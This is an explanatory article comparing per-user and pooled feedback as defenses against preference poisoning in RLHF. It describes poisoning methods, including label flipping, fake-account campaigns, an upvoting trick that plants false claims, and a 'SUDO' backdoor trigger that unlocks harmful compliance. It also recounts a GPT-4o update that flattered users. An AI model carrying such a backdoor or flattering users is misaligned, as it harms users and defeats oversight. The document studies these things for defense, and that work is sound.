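# Per-user versus pooled feedback as a defense against preference poisoning

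## How models learn from feedback and how that feedback is poisoned

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's judgments. A paid worker compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one, or a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. Training then makes the assistant more likely to write the kind of answer people liked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anyone who can submit ratings or comparisons can attempt *preference poisoning*, which means deliberately submitting false ones so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants.

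The effect of a false rating depends partly on which model is trained on it. A developer can pool everyone's feedback to train one shared model, train a separate model for each user on that user's feedback alone, or combine a shared model with a small personal component. It is not obvious which arrangement best withstands poisoning. A purely personal model is unaffected by strangers' ratings, but if an intruder manages to add ratings to that user's feedback, other people's honest ratings cannot dilute them.

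### From a comparison to a changed assistant

The developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then trains it on examples of good answers, and then on feedback from people who compare answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give two reasons for using comparisons. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate, and people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

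The comparisons train a *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score, r. It is often a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that outputs a single number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

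Training runs the formula backwards, adjusting the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as they can. So if 100 people compare these two answers and 73 choose A, the fitted difference comes out at about 1. Now let someone add 30 false votes for B. A has 73 votes out of 130, or 56%, and the difference shrinks to about 0.25. With 47 false votes B overtakes A, 74 to 73. (Real reward models don't keep a tally for each pair. They score answers by features that many answers share, so votes on one pair also move the scores of answers that nobody compared. This makes a reward model useful on new questions, and it also carries false votes to them.)

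In the last stage, the assistant writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the version that entered this stage. Rando and Tramèr (2023) stress in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that because humans label nothing at this stage, an attacker who mislabels comparisons must rely on the reward model to pass the error on to the assistant. They found that reward models were rather easy to poison but that the final assistant was surprisingly hard to poison.

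Two popular methods skip the reward model, so a false label affects the assistant directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) does not need paired answers. It makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. Both methods use an earlier copy of the model as the baseline for these changes.

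### Who supplies false feedback, and why

An attacker can either flip the label on an existing comparison or inject new entries. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists several experiments since 2023 in which one of these methods succeeded against models trained on feedback collected in advance. Flipping gives the attacker less control, but *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls it "arguably the most realistic" case, since an annotator usually receives a fixed question with two fixed answers and chooses only which answer is better. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also limits the attacker to flipping labels. But several kinds of people have access to feedback, and some can change more than the label.

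A dishonest paid labeler may write the questions as well as judge the answers. In the public Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person chose each prompt and ranked the two answers to it. Rando and Tramèr suggest splitting the two jobs as a safeguard. Quality control on such work can be loose. According to internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained and Futurism summarized, contractors in a Scale AI program that trained Google's systems submitted gibberish and incorrect information between March 2023 and April 2024, and in many cases still got paid. Nothing suggests that they wanted to steer a model, but a program that pays for gibberish would probably not catch a careful liar. Judgments submitted from a person's account may also come from a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites research in which 34% of participants on the crowdwork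 platform Prolific admitted using language models for open-ended questions, which ask for written answers rather than comparisons.

An ordinary user of a chatbot has less control, because the model writes the answer and the user can only rate it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that works despite this limit. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a chosen false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. A few hundred such ratings were enough to change the claims a small model produced in other conversations.

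One attacker can run many *fake accounts* to gain the influence of many people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) traces more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which the company attributed to three rival laboratories. It also found one reseller running over 20,000 accounts at once. The accounts were used to copy the model's abilities, and Anthropic reported no false ratings, but the case shows that attackers can obtain accounts in such numbers and replace those a company bans. Synchronized timing and shared payment methods helped expose one of the campaigns, so a poisoner would have to hide the same traces.

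Someone who tampers with a dataset directly doesn't need a user account. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a malicious training platform that finds a customer's comparisons on one topic and swaps the preferred and rejected answers. The experiments in *Best-of-Venom* (2024) instead involved adding new entries to public preference datasets. A language model wrote these entries to resemble the preferred replies but mention a chosen company or group in a chosen tone.

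The remaining attacker takes over another person's account, with a stolen password or an unlocked laptop, and submits ratings in that person's name. In a large pool these are one user's ratings among many, but when a model learns from a single user's feedback, the intruder may supply most of it.

Honest errors and honest disagreements are separate from poisoning. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Differences in honest users' true preferences are called *heterogeneity*, and they make poisoning harder to spot because a person with unusual tastes and a person who lies may give the same labels.

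Attackers also have different goals. Some want to make the model worse across the board. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes such attacks as often hard to detect, because the false data can look statistically like the rest. Others want a targeted change, such as praise for one product; the targets in *Best-of-Venom* included Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. A *backdoor* is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats it as a special case of a targeted attack. Rando and Tramèr used the word "SUDO" as their trigger. Their annotator added it to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as the better one, so that the finished assistant would comply with such requests when the word was present and refuse them otherwise. Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

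### Whose feedback can change whose model

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares three reward model designs, which differ most plainly in whose feedback they learn from. A *pooled reward model* learns from everyone's comparisons, often after they are merged by majority vote, and gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. An *individual reward model* belongs to one user and adapts only to that user's comparisons. *Shared-base personalization* trains common components on everyone's feedback and adds a small part learned from one user, such as a short list of numbers that represents that user's tastes.

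| Design | Whose feedback can change a given user's model | Whose models a false rating can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Everyone's | Everyone's |
| Individual | Only that user's | Only that user's |
| Shared base with a personal part | That user's, and everyone's through the base | One user's through the personal part, everyone's through the base |

The same division applies to DPO and KTO, where the assistant itself takes the place of the reward model. In the individual design, the user is the model's only *principal*, the person whose wishes it should follow, and the only person whose feedback trains it. But the models still share a starting point. Dong and colleagues built every individual reward model on the same pretrained language model, LLaMA-2-7B, and any practical system would do something similar. The individual design therefore keeps out other people's feedback but doesn't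 protect against a fault already present in the shared pretrained model.

The learning described so far changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Assistants also adapt to people in a simpler way, by keeping notes and consulting them when they answer, which leaves the weights unchanged. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes how ChatGPT draws on details that a user has asked it to remember and on information from past chats. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that since April 2025 a background process has picked out memories from the chat history without being asked.

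A false note in a user's saved memory affects one account, and the owner can read it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a summary page where users can correct entries or forbid their use. A false rating that has already altered a model's weights leaves no entry to delete. Removing a saved memory still takes some care, since OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

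A system can also combine the two kinds of learning. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) write a text summary of each user and feed it to a shared reward model, so the personal part is text and the shared part is the model's weights. Notes about individual users can also become pooled training data. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on.

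### Effort and reach

We can compare attacks on these designs by their effort and reach. *Effort* is the number of false ratings and accounts an attack requires, and the access the attacker must have. Researchers often report one part of effort, the *poisoning ratio*, as the share of the training feedback that the attacker supplied. *Reach* is the number of users whose model changes when the attack succeeds.

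A hypothetical example shows why neither per-user nor pooled feedback is a sufficient defense on its own. Suppose 5,000 users have each given 200 honest ratings, and an attack on either design works once about 5% of the ratings are false. An attacker needs 10 false ratings (10 out of 210) to poison one user's individual model, which affects only that user. Poisoning a pooled model trained on all million honest ratings takes 50,000 false ones and affects all 5,000 users. Both attacks therefore require 10 false ratings per affected user, but the 10 aimed at an individual model must come from the victim's account, while the 50,000 can come from any accounts. This makes the individual model easier to attack for someone who has access to one victim's account, and the pooled model easier for someone who wants to influence the whole population, since they don't have to break into 5,000 accounts.

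The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that an attack needs a fixed percentage of false ratings to succeed. If it instead needs a fixed *number*, regardless of the amount of honest feedback, then each user who joins the pool reduces the number of false ratings needed per victim.

### What companies do with ratings

The large AI companies pool user feedback, at least according to what they have published. The clearest evidence that pooled ratings affect everyone's model is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside other changes. In the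 company's assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and user feedback probably amplified the shift. No attacker was involved, so the episode doesn't show how much effort an attack would take.

Current policies keep that route open. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (August 2026) lets individual users opt out of training, but if they then rate a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Business customers' data is excluded by default. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when users of its consumer products rate a reply, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on the feedback. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?*, its business customers can also allow training on their data by rating a reply. Google's *Gemini Apps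 Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying answers allow specially trained staff to review feedback and Google to use it to develop its machine-learning technologies.

These policies are worded in general terms or with "may," so they don't show how much a click affects training today or how feedback is filtered beforehand. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the account. This protects privacy, but a developer who wants to limit how many ratings one account contributes must count them before removing the link, and feedback no longer linked to a user cannot train a model for that user.

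Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its model from feedback much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and adjusts the weights. Cursor can release a new version, after automated tests, as often as every five hours. The pooled feedback is largely behavior rather than deliberate ratings, so a poisoner would have to fake the behavior instead of clicking a false rating. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would limit a false signal's reach to one customer's staff instead of all users.

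## The case for pooling everyone's feedback

The argument for pooling as a defense assumes that honest users outnumber dishonest ones, so honest ratings outweigh false ones. A developer who has everyone's ratings can also compare users, spot unusual ones, and learn what nearly all of them agree on, including what they consider unsafe. The developer can't make these comparisons when a model is trained by only one person. The studies that support this argument mostly compare pooling methods, so they show how to make a pool harder to poison, but not whether a pool resists the same attack better than individual models do.

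### Outvoting false ratings

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 honest people choose answer A over answer B, which gives a fitted score difference of about 1. Ten false votes for B cut that difference to 0.68. If 1,000 honest people vote in the same proportions, the same ten false votes cut it only to 0.96, and with 10,000 honest votes they barely change it. Honest mistakes also tend to cancel out in a large pool, because people err in different directions. The protection against false votes depends on their number staying roughly fixed as the pool grows, and an attacker with enough fake accounts can increase that number too.

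Outvoting works less well if one person can report an extreme value. Suppose nine raters give an answer +1 and a tenth gives it −20. The mean is −1.1, so one rater has outweighed the other nine. The median, the middle value once the scores are in order, is still +1, and would be however low the tenth score was. The median is a simple case of *robust aggregation*, which means combining contributions so that a minority of false ones cannot move the result far.

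Another such rule is the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed number of scores at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one score from each end here leaves eight scores of +1. But if two raters report −20, one of those scores remains and the result is about −1.6. The developer therefore has to guess in advance how many liars to allow for.

Statisticians compare these rules by their *breakdown point*, the smallest share of contributions that can push the result arbitrarily far. A single rater can do this to a mean, however many others there are, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. A trimmed mean breaks down once the liars exceed the share it cuts from each end. The median's breakdown point is one half. In the group of ten, four liars leave the median at +1, five pull it to −9.5, and six can set it to any value.

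Someone who compares two answers can't enter a score of −20. The closest they can come is to submit many more comparisons than other people, such as twenty for every one. A developer can cap the number of comparisons per account, or fit a separate reward model to each person and take the median of the fits. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Buening et al., 2025) uses the median method to limit what labelers gain by misreporting. Both remedies require the developer to know which account each comparison came from.

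### Fitting a reward model when some comparisons are false

A developer who cannot trace the raters can still look for comparisons that fit badly with the rest. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) assumes an attacker who sees the whole dataset and may alter up to a fraction ε of its entries, changing the labels, the answers' features or both. Its method fits a reward model, sets aside the fraction ε of comparisons least probable under that model, refits it to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. This method, called trimmed maximum likelihood, applies the idea of the trimmed mean to comparisons.

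In the voting example, trimming helps while A still leads but makes the result worse once false votes put B ahead. With 30 false votes added, A has 73 votes and B has 57. The first fit slightly favors A, which makes each vote for B less probable than each vote for A, so the method discards 30 votes for B, the true number of false votes. It cannot identify which of the 57 are false, but the remaining 73 and 27 votes restore the original difference of about 1. With 47 false votes, B leads 74 to 73, so the method discards 47 votes for A, and B's lead grows to 74 to 26.

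Mandal and colleagues prove limits on how far the final behavior can fall short of the best possible. The proof assumes that the developer knows ε, that the true reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance, and that the data cover the possible comparisons well. The shortfall grows roughly in proportion to ε with the most even coverage, and with the square root or the fourth root of ε under two other coverage conditions. For ε = 1%, these factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by terms that grow with the number of features and the length of the task, so even a guarantee against a 1% attack can be weak. The guarantee also doesn't apply directly to language models, because their reward is not a weighted sum of features fixed in advance.

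Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but limit its influence. They add a correction term δ to the usual formula, with a separate value for each comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + δ)

A penalty on δ keeps most of these corrections at zero. When a label contradicts the scores that the rest of the data support, giving that comparison a large δ adds less to the total loss than changing the scores would, which limits the label's effect on the reward model. In a simplified setting with finitely many questions and answers, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true reward as data accumulate, provided that the number of false labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. An attack that supplies 100 false labels among 10,000 and 1,000 among a million satisfies this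 condition, but one that always supplies 1% doesn't. The proof formalizes the outvoting argument and has the same weakness.

The researchers then added the correction to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on two public preference datasets, without planting any false labels. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those the model gave before preference training. In dialogue, it chose the corrected version's answers 64.13% of the time, against 59.88% for ordinary DPO. For summaries, the figures were 62.13% and 57.71%. The method flagged 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons as outliers, so ordinary human labels seem to contain enough errors for such a correction to be useful. The corrected version also outperformed DPO when the researchers flipped labels at random.

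Random flips are a mild test, since an attacker would choose which labels to flip. A harsher experiment in the same paper, using simulated robots, reversed the labels on the comparisons where one option was most clearly better. With about a quarter of the labels reversed, a simulated cheetah trained by the standard method earned 9% as much reward as one trained on the true reward. With the correction it earned 21%, which is still a failure.

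Later work has mostly extended these ideas to other settings. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models that review each other's choice of which comparisons to keep. With 40% noise in the labels, this raised scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study systems that keep collecting feedback during training, and prove that specially designed false preferences can mislead existing algorithms of this kind. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) covers settings with several agents.

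### Comparing the raters

If the developer does know who rated what, it can also use the pool to judge people by how their ratings compare with everyone else's. Safebot, a chatbot that users teach by suggesting replies, did this with two simple counting rules, both of which need feedback from more than one user. According to *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants*, Safebot removed all the replies a user had taught it if two of them were marked as malicious by *different* users. To protect good replies from false accusations, it also counted how often people had accepted each reply, and it did not investigate a well-used reply after a single complaint.

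Newer methods estimate annotators' reliability statistically. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* does this for each annotator, infers the probable true label for each comparison, and gives more weight in training to labels on which annotators agree.

*COBRA* processes an organization's collected feedback before it is used for training. It sorts sources into trusted and suspicious groups and gives the trusted group more influence when its members agree. When feedback becomes unstable, it follows the group whose scores vary less. The developer reports that in a demonstration, accuracy under corrupted feedback rose from 48% without protection to 73% with it. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters. The developer does not give the share of false feedback or the attacker's strategy, so the gain is hard to compare with other results. The variance rule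 also looks risky, because a thousand fake accounts running the same script would agree with each other far more than a thousand honest people do. Only COBRA's "trusted anchors," sources the operator already trusts, would stop the system from following the fake accounts.

A large dataset can reveal suspect comparisons even without the raters' identities. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. They found 32 features related to safety and scored each comparison by how strongly its preferred answer showed the safe ones. Discarding the lowest-scoring comparisons improved the reward model's safety score. Flipping a small number of the highest-scoring ones lowered it substantially but barely affected ordinary chat, so an attacker could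 use the same ranking to choose which labels to corrupt. One user could hardly supply enough comparisons for this kind of analysis.

### When most of the raters are wrong

Every rule that compares raters only with one another fails in the same way if liars become the majority. Suppose six of ten raters say they prefer B and four say they prefer A. A could be better and the six lying, or B could be better and the four lying. The ratings are identical in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. A rule can choose between the two cases by assuming that the majority is honest, but the ratings can't justify that assumption.

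Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by checking raters against an outside standard. All raters start with equal weight. On a small share of occasions, 10% in most of their simulations, the system consults an "axiom", a rule or fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It then multiplies each rater's weight by e^(−ηd), where d is the distance between the rating and the axiom's value and η sets how sharply the weight falls as d grows. The reward used for training is the weighted average of everyone's ratings.

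In one simulation, an agent moves around a grid where stepping in lava has a true reward of −50. Eight out of ten raters report −1 instead, and also report a high reward for a worthless square. Checking the reward at the lava shows that these raters are off by 49 points. With η = 0.5, that one check multiplies their weight by e^(−24.5), or roughly 23 trillionths, so the honest raters' feedback dominates. Using the mean or median of the ratings instead leads the agent to the worthless square. In a different simulation, Ghasemi and Crowley tested the 1979 Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each rater's reliability from agreement with the others. It performed best when 20% of raters were biased but failed at 60%, while the new method still worked at 80%. At 100%, every method failed.

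Ghasemi and Crowley also prove a limit on how much a dishonest rater can bias reports without losing weight faster than honest raters. Let σ be the average error of the outside check. An honest rater's reports then differ from the check by about σ on average, while reports biased by an amount b differ by at least b − σ. To avoid losing weight faster, the dishonest rater needs b − σ ≤ σ, so b can be at most 2σ. They conclude that a dishonest rater who stays within this limit is no longer effectively adversarial. That is too optimistic if the check is imprecise. On a scale from −1 to +1, a check that is off by 0.25 on average allows a bias of 0.5, which is enough to reverse the order of two answers whose true scores differ by less than 0.5.

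The proof also requires the check to be right on average about the true reward, and a rule about lava clearly isn't right about everything. The rule still exposed the lying raters in the grid because they lied about both the lava and the worthless square. The settings listed for another test, with a simulated hopping robot, use the true reward itself as the check, although Ghasemi and Crowley elsewhere describe a simpler check for forward movement. None of the simulations involved a language model.

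A developer could run the same outside check on one user's ratings or on a pool. The pool helps once the check finds dishonest accounts, because the model can then rely more on the others. If a model has only one source of feedback and an intruder controls that source, 100% of its feedback is compromised.

A patient attacker could rate honestly wherever a check is likely and lie only about the chosen target. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) addresses this problem by letting trust in a rater depend on the subject. The simulation had ten raters. Two were honest, three were honest on half the cases and reversed their scores on the rest, and five gave nearly the top score to everything. Taking the median of the scores did even worse than taking the mean, presumably because half the scores carried no information about which option was better. A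 method that learned from audits when to trust each rater recovered the truth. It needed audits in about 5% of rounds and failed below about 1%.

This follow-up paper also generalizes the argument about the six and four raters into a theorem that, without outside checks, no learning rule can avoid a steady rate of errors on subjects where liars may be the majority. (As written, the proof assigns the liars' reports in a way that would let an observer tell its two cases apart. The argument works if the honest and dishonest groups exchange roles, as in the example above.) Honest users therefore need to be the majority on the subject under attack. If only 40 honest users have rated answers about a small company, 41 fake accounts outnumber them there, even if the pool contains millions of ratings on other subjects. Random audits would be a slow way to detect the attack. If one question in 1,000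 concerns that company and the developer audits 5% of ratings, only about one in 20,000 ratings would be an audited rating about the company.

### What nearly everyone agrees on

The case for pooling is stronger on subjects where honest people all agree, and safety is the obvious candidate. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, divide each user's reward into a personal part and a shared part that subtracts a penalty K from any unsafe answer. Suppose personal tastes can add or subtract at most 1 point. A safe answer then scores at least −1 and an unsafe one at most 1 − K, so if K is greater than 2, every user prefers every safe answer to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a pooled reward model trained on unlimited data keeps this ordering, however much the users disagree about everything else.

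The pooled model treats those disagreements unevenly. With enough data, it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose there are two safe answers, A and B, and an unsafe answer, U, and 80% of users rank them A, B, U while the other 20% rank them B, A, U. Each answer's shares from its two comparisons add up to 1.8 for A, 1.2 for B and 0 for U. The unsafe answer comes last, as everyone wants, but the model also scores A above B for the users who prefer B.

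Lin and Brown show that a large enough group can determine the whole ranking, and that with ten possible answers, a group that supplies more than 90% of the data always does. They also trained reward models for simulated robots on data that represented the majority's preference ten times as heavily as the others. The models still scored safe behavior above unsafe behavior, but they gave too high a score to behavior that suited the majority.

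Their remedy learns different users' preferences as separate skills, and another component combines those skills to perform new tasks. Across six simulated environments, it averaged 2–3% as many safety violations as an agent trained on the task alone, and over 90% of the task performance of a method that was given the true safety rule. It also avoided harmful answers in a test with language-style choices, but that test had only one question and three categories of response.

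None of this assumes an attacker, and the shared preference for safety is fairly fragile under attack. In the example with A, B and U, suppose the data contain every pair equally often. If more than 37.5% of raters falsely report the order U, A, B, then U's Borda count exceeds B's, and the model prefers an unsafe answer to a safe one even if most raters prefer the safe one. When Lin and Brown flipped labels at random, safety deteriorated while task performance hardly changed. They acknowledge that users may give intentionally misleading feedback and leave robustness to it for future work.

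### Honest people who disagree with the majority

The main objection to robust pooling is that it treats an honest minority much like an attacker. If eight of ten users prefer short answers and two prefer long ones, the median is the same whether those two are lying or like detail. Bukharin and colleagues list ambiguity, lack of training and "personal bias" as reasons for incorrect labels, but some of what their method would correct as personal bias may be a sincere preference.

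Trimming can almost erase a preference that more than a quarter of users hold. In the earlier example, 100 honest voters split 73 for A and 27 for B. Even with no attacker, a developer who expects 23% of the votes to be false would set aside 23 votes for B. That leaves 73 to 4, which gives a score difference of 2.9 instead of 1 and a prediction that 95% of people prefer A.

Supporters of robust methods can answer that wrongly distrusting someone does less harm than wrongly trusting them. In work on contextual trust, Ghasemi and Crowley prove that trusting a liar leaves a permanent error in what the system learns, while distrusting an honest rater only slows learning by reducing the usable data. But they assume that all honest raters report the same true reward, apart from noise, so one honest rater can replace another. When honest people want different things, leaving out the minority removes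 information that more feedback from the majority can't replace.

A better approach is to judge raters on questions that have a right answer. A user who likes long replies and correctly marks false statements would pass an outside check on facts and keep full influence. So would an attacker who is truthful about facts but falsely claims to prefer replies that praise a certain brand. A developer who accepts unusual tastes therefore has to accept some lies about taste, unless other evidence, such as synchronized timing across accounts, exposes the liar.

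Pooling is therefore easiest to defend for matters such as refusing dangerous requests, where few honest users would hold the views that a robust aggregation rule discards. On matters of taste, a pooled reward model gives users in the minority the answer the majority prefers, even when nobody is attacking the model.

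## The case for learning from each person alone

The argument for giving each user a separate model depends on isolating that model from other people's feedback. If a user called Ana has a model that learns only from her ratings, strangers can't use theirs to change it. Ana can change it, but she has to live with the result, so she gains nothing by misinforming it. If both premises hold, nobody has both the access and the motive to poison Ana's model.

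The access premise fails if any part of Ana's model learned from other people's feedback, such as a reward model trained on everyone's ratings or the starting model that a new user gets before rating anything. A stranger's false ratings can then reach Ana through the shared part. The premise also assumes that all feedback from Ana's account comes from Ana, so an intruder with her password would break it even if nothing were shared.

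Sharing feedback also weakens the premise about motive. When other people's ratings help decide what Ana gets, she may do better by lying about what she wants. Voters face the same temptation, and most of the formal support for learning from each person alone comes from voting theory.

### Why people would lie to a shared model

A training method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. Buening et al. prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different tastes are not strategyproof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each labeler's reward separately and chooses the behavior with the highest total, using cautious estimates where data are scarce.

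Their counterexample needs only two people. Suppose Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both people report honestly, A scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B scores 0.75, so the system picks A. Now Ana claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. A's total falls to 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and B's stays at 0.75, so the system picks B, which Ana prefers. A similar lie works against the other method, MaxMin-RLHF, which optimizes for the least satisfied person.

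One such liar can deprive everyone else of nearly all the value they would have received. Suppose 100 people each care slightly about accuracy, with a weight of 0.01, and Ana cares only about humor, with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.9996 units of accuracy. Answer B has no accuracy, 0.02 units of humor, and 0.9998 units of emoji, which nobody cares about. If everyone reports honestly, A's total is 0.9996 and B's is 0.02. If Ana instead claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1, B's reported total rises to 0.9998 and B wins. B's true total value is still 0.02, and all of it goes to Ana.

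This example follows the construction in the proof, and it works only because the honest people care so little. Ana can report a weight as large as the other hundred's combined, but her lie would fail if each of them cared twice as much. The finding that one strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad therefore describes the worst case, and it applies to a method that adds up each person's estimated weights.

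An ordinary pooled reward model doesn't estimate each person's weights separately, which limits how much one person can influence it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pooled model has the same average effect on people's welfare as a system that answers each question by picking a labeler at random and following that person's choice. The proof assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the questions in training resemble those in use. Under these assumptions, Ana's influence can't exceed her share of the labels, but she can use more of that share by exaggerating. If she mildly prefers detailed answers, honest labeling might mean choosing them 73% of the time. By choosing them every time, she makes her preference look stronger and gets detailed answers more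 often.

Ana may also gain by misreporting how she ranks answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, treats annotators as strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. According to earlier work it cites, one incentive to lie comes from the Borda count, the voting rule that pooled reward models implicitly apply. Suppose two people rank three answers A, B, C and three people rank them B, A, C. B wins with an average Borda score of 1.6 against 1.4 for A. If the two who prefer A falsely put B last, B's score drops to 1.2 and A wins with the same 1.4 as before.

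### What strategyproofness costs a group

A theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s severely limits a developer's search for a better method, one that serves the group well and gives nobody a reason to lie. When voters may rank three or more possible outcomes in any order, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed outcomes.

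Buening et al. extend this limit on voting rules to training on feedback. They turn any election into a feedback problem by treating each candidate as a possible model behavior and each voter as a labeler. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed behaviors.

A group can lose out when one member's preferences decide the format for everyone. Suppose Ana likes answers in bullet points, Ben likes tables and Chloe likes long essays. Each values their own favorite at 1 and the other two people's favorites at 0, and all three value short paragraphs at 0.99. Short paragraphs are the best choice for the group, with a total value of 2.97. Always following Ana gives everyone bullet points, for a total of 1. Following one of the three at random also gives a total of 1.

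A method that chooses between two fixed options does no better if those options are bullet points and tables. It would do well if one option were short paragraphs, but it must fix the pair before anyone reports a preference. The proof includes many possible compromises, so any fixed pair will usually miss the one people want. Adding up everyone's reported scores does find the short paragraphs, but Ana's lie about warmth showed that this method isn't strategyproof.

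With k labelers, the compromise is worth almost k in total, while one person's favorite is worth 1. Any strategyproof method can therefore do k times worse than the best choice, or 100 times worse with 100 labelers. Buening et al. describe this as a worst case. If all 100 people want the same thing, a method that follows one of them gives the others what they want too.

The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options, because a majority vote between two options is strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this exception by treating a system's work as a long series of choices between two options and letting people vote on each choice separately, so nobody has a reason to lie. The method suits a recommendation between two kidney patients well, but it doesn't carry over directly to an assistant that writes a paragraph, because the assistant is choosing among an enormous number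 of possible paragraphs.

### A median that leaves little to gain

Buening et al. propose a repair, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that best explains a labeler's recorded choices.) The method works as follows:

1. Estimate how much weight each labeler puts on each feature, using that labeler's comparisons alone.
2. Draw a margin of error around each estimate.
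3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins.
4. Score each possible behavior by the least favorable of these medians, and choose the behavior with the best score.

If the median for length is positive, the model writes longer answers. As with the ten raters' scores earlier, one extreme report can't move the median far. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* points out that people who each want an estimate to land near their own value can manipulate the mean by misreporting, but not the median.

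Buening et al. take the median of each feature separately, and this choice of median matters. Researchers who combine whole models often use the geometric median instead, which is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* finds that this median isn't even approximately strategyproof in general, although with many users the gain from lying stays within a factor that depends on how their preferences are distributed.

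The repair requires three assumptions. Each person's reward must be a weighted sum of features that the developer knows in advance. The model must be able to raise or lower each feature independently, which rules out pairs such as thoroughness and brevity. And each labeler's comparisons must cover the whole range of things the model might do, because a lie could push it toward behavior far from the best. Under these assumptions, Buening et al. prove a limit on what a labeler can gain by lying:

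gain ≤ c · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

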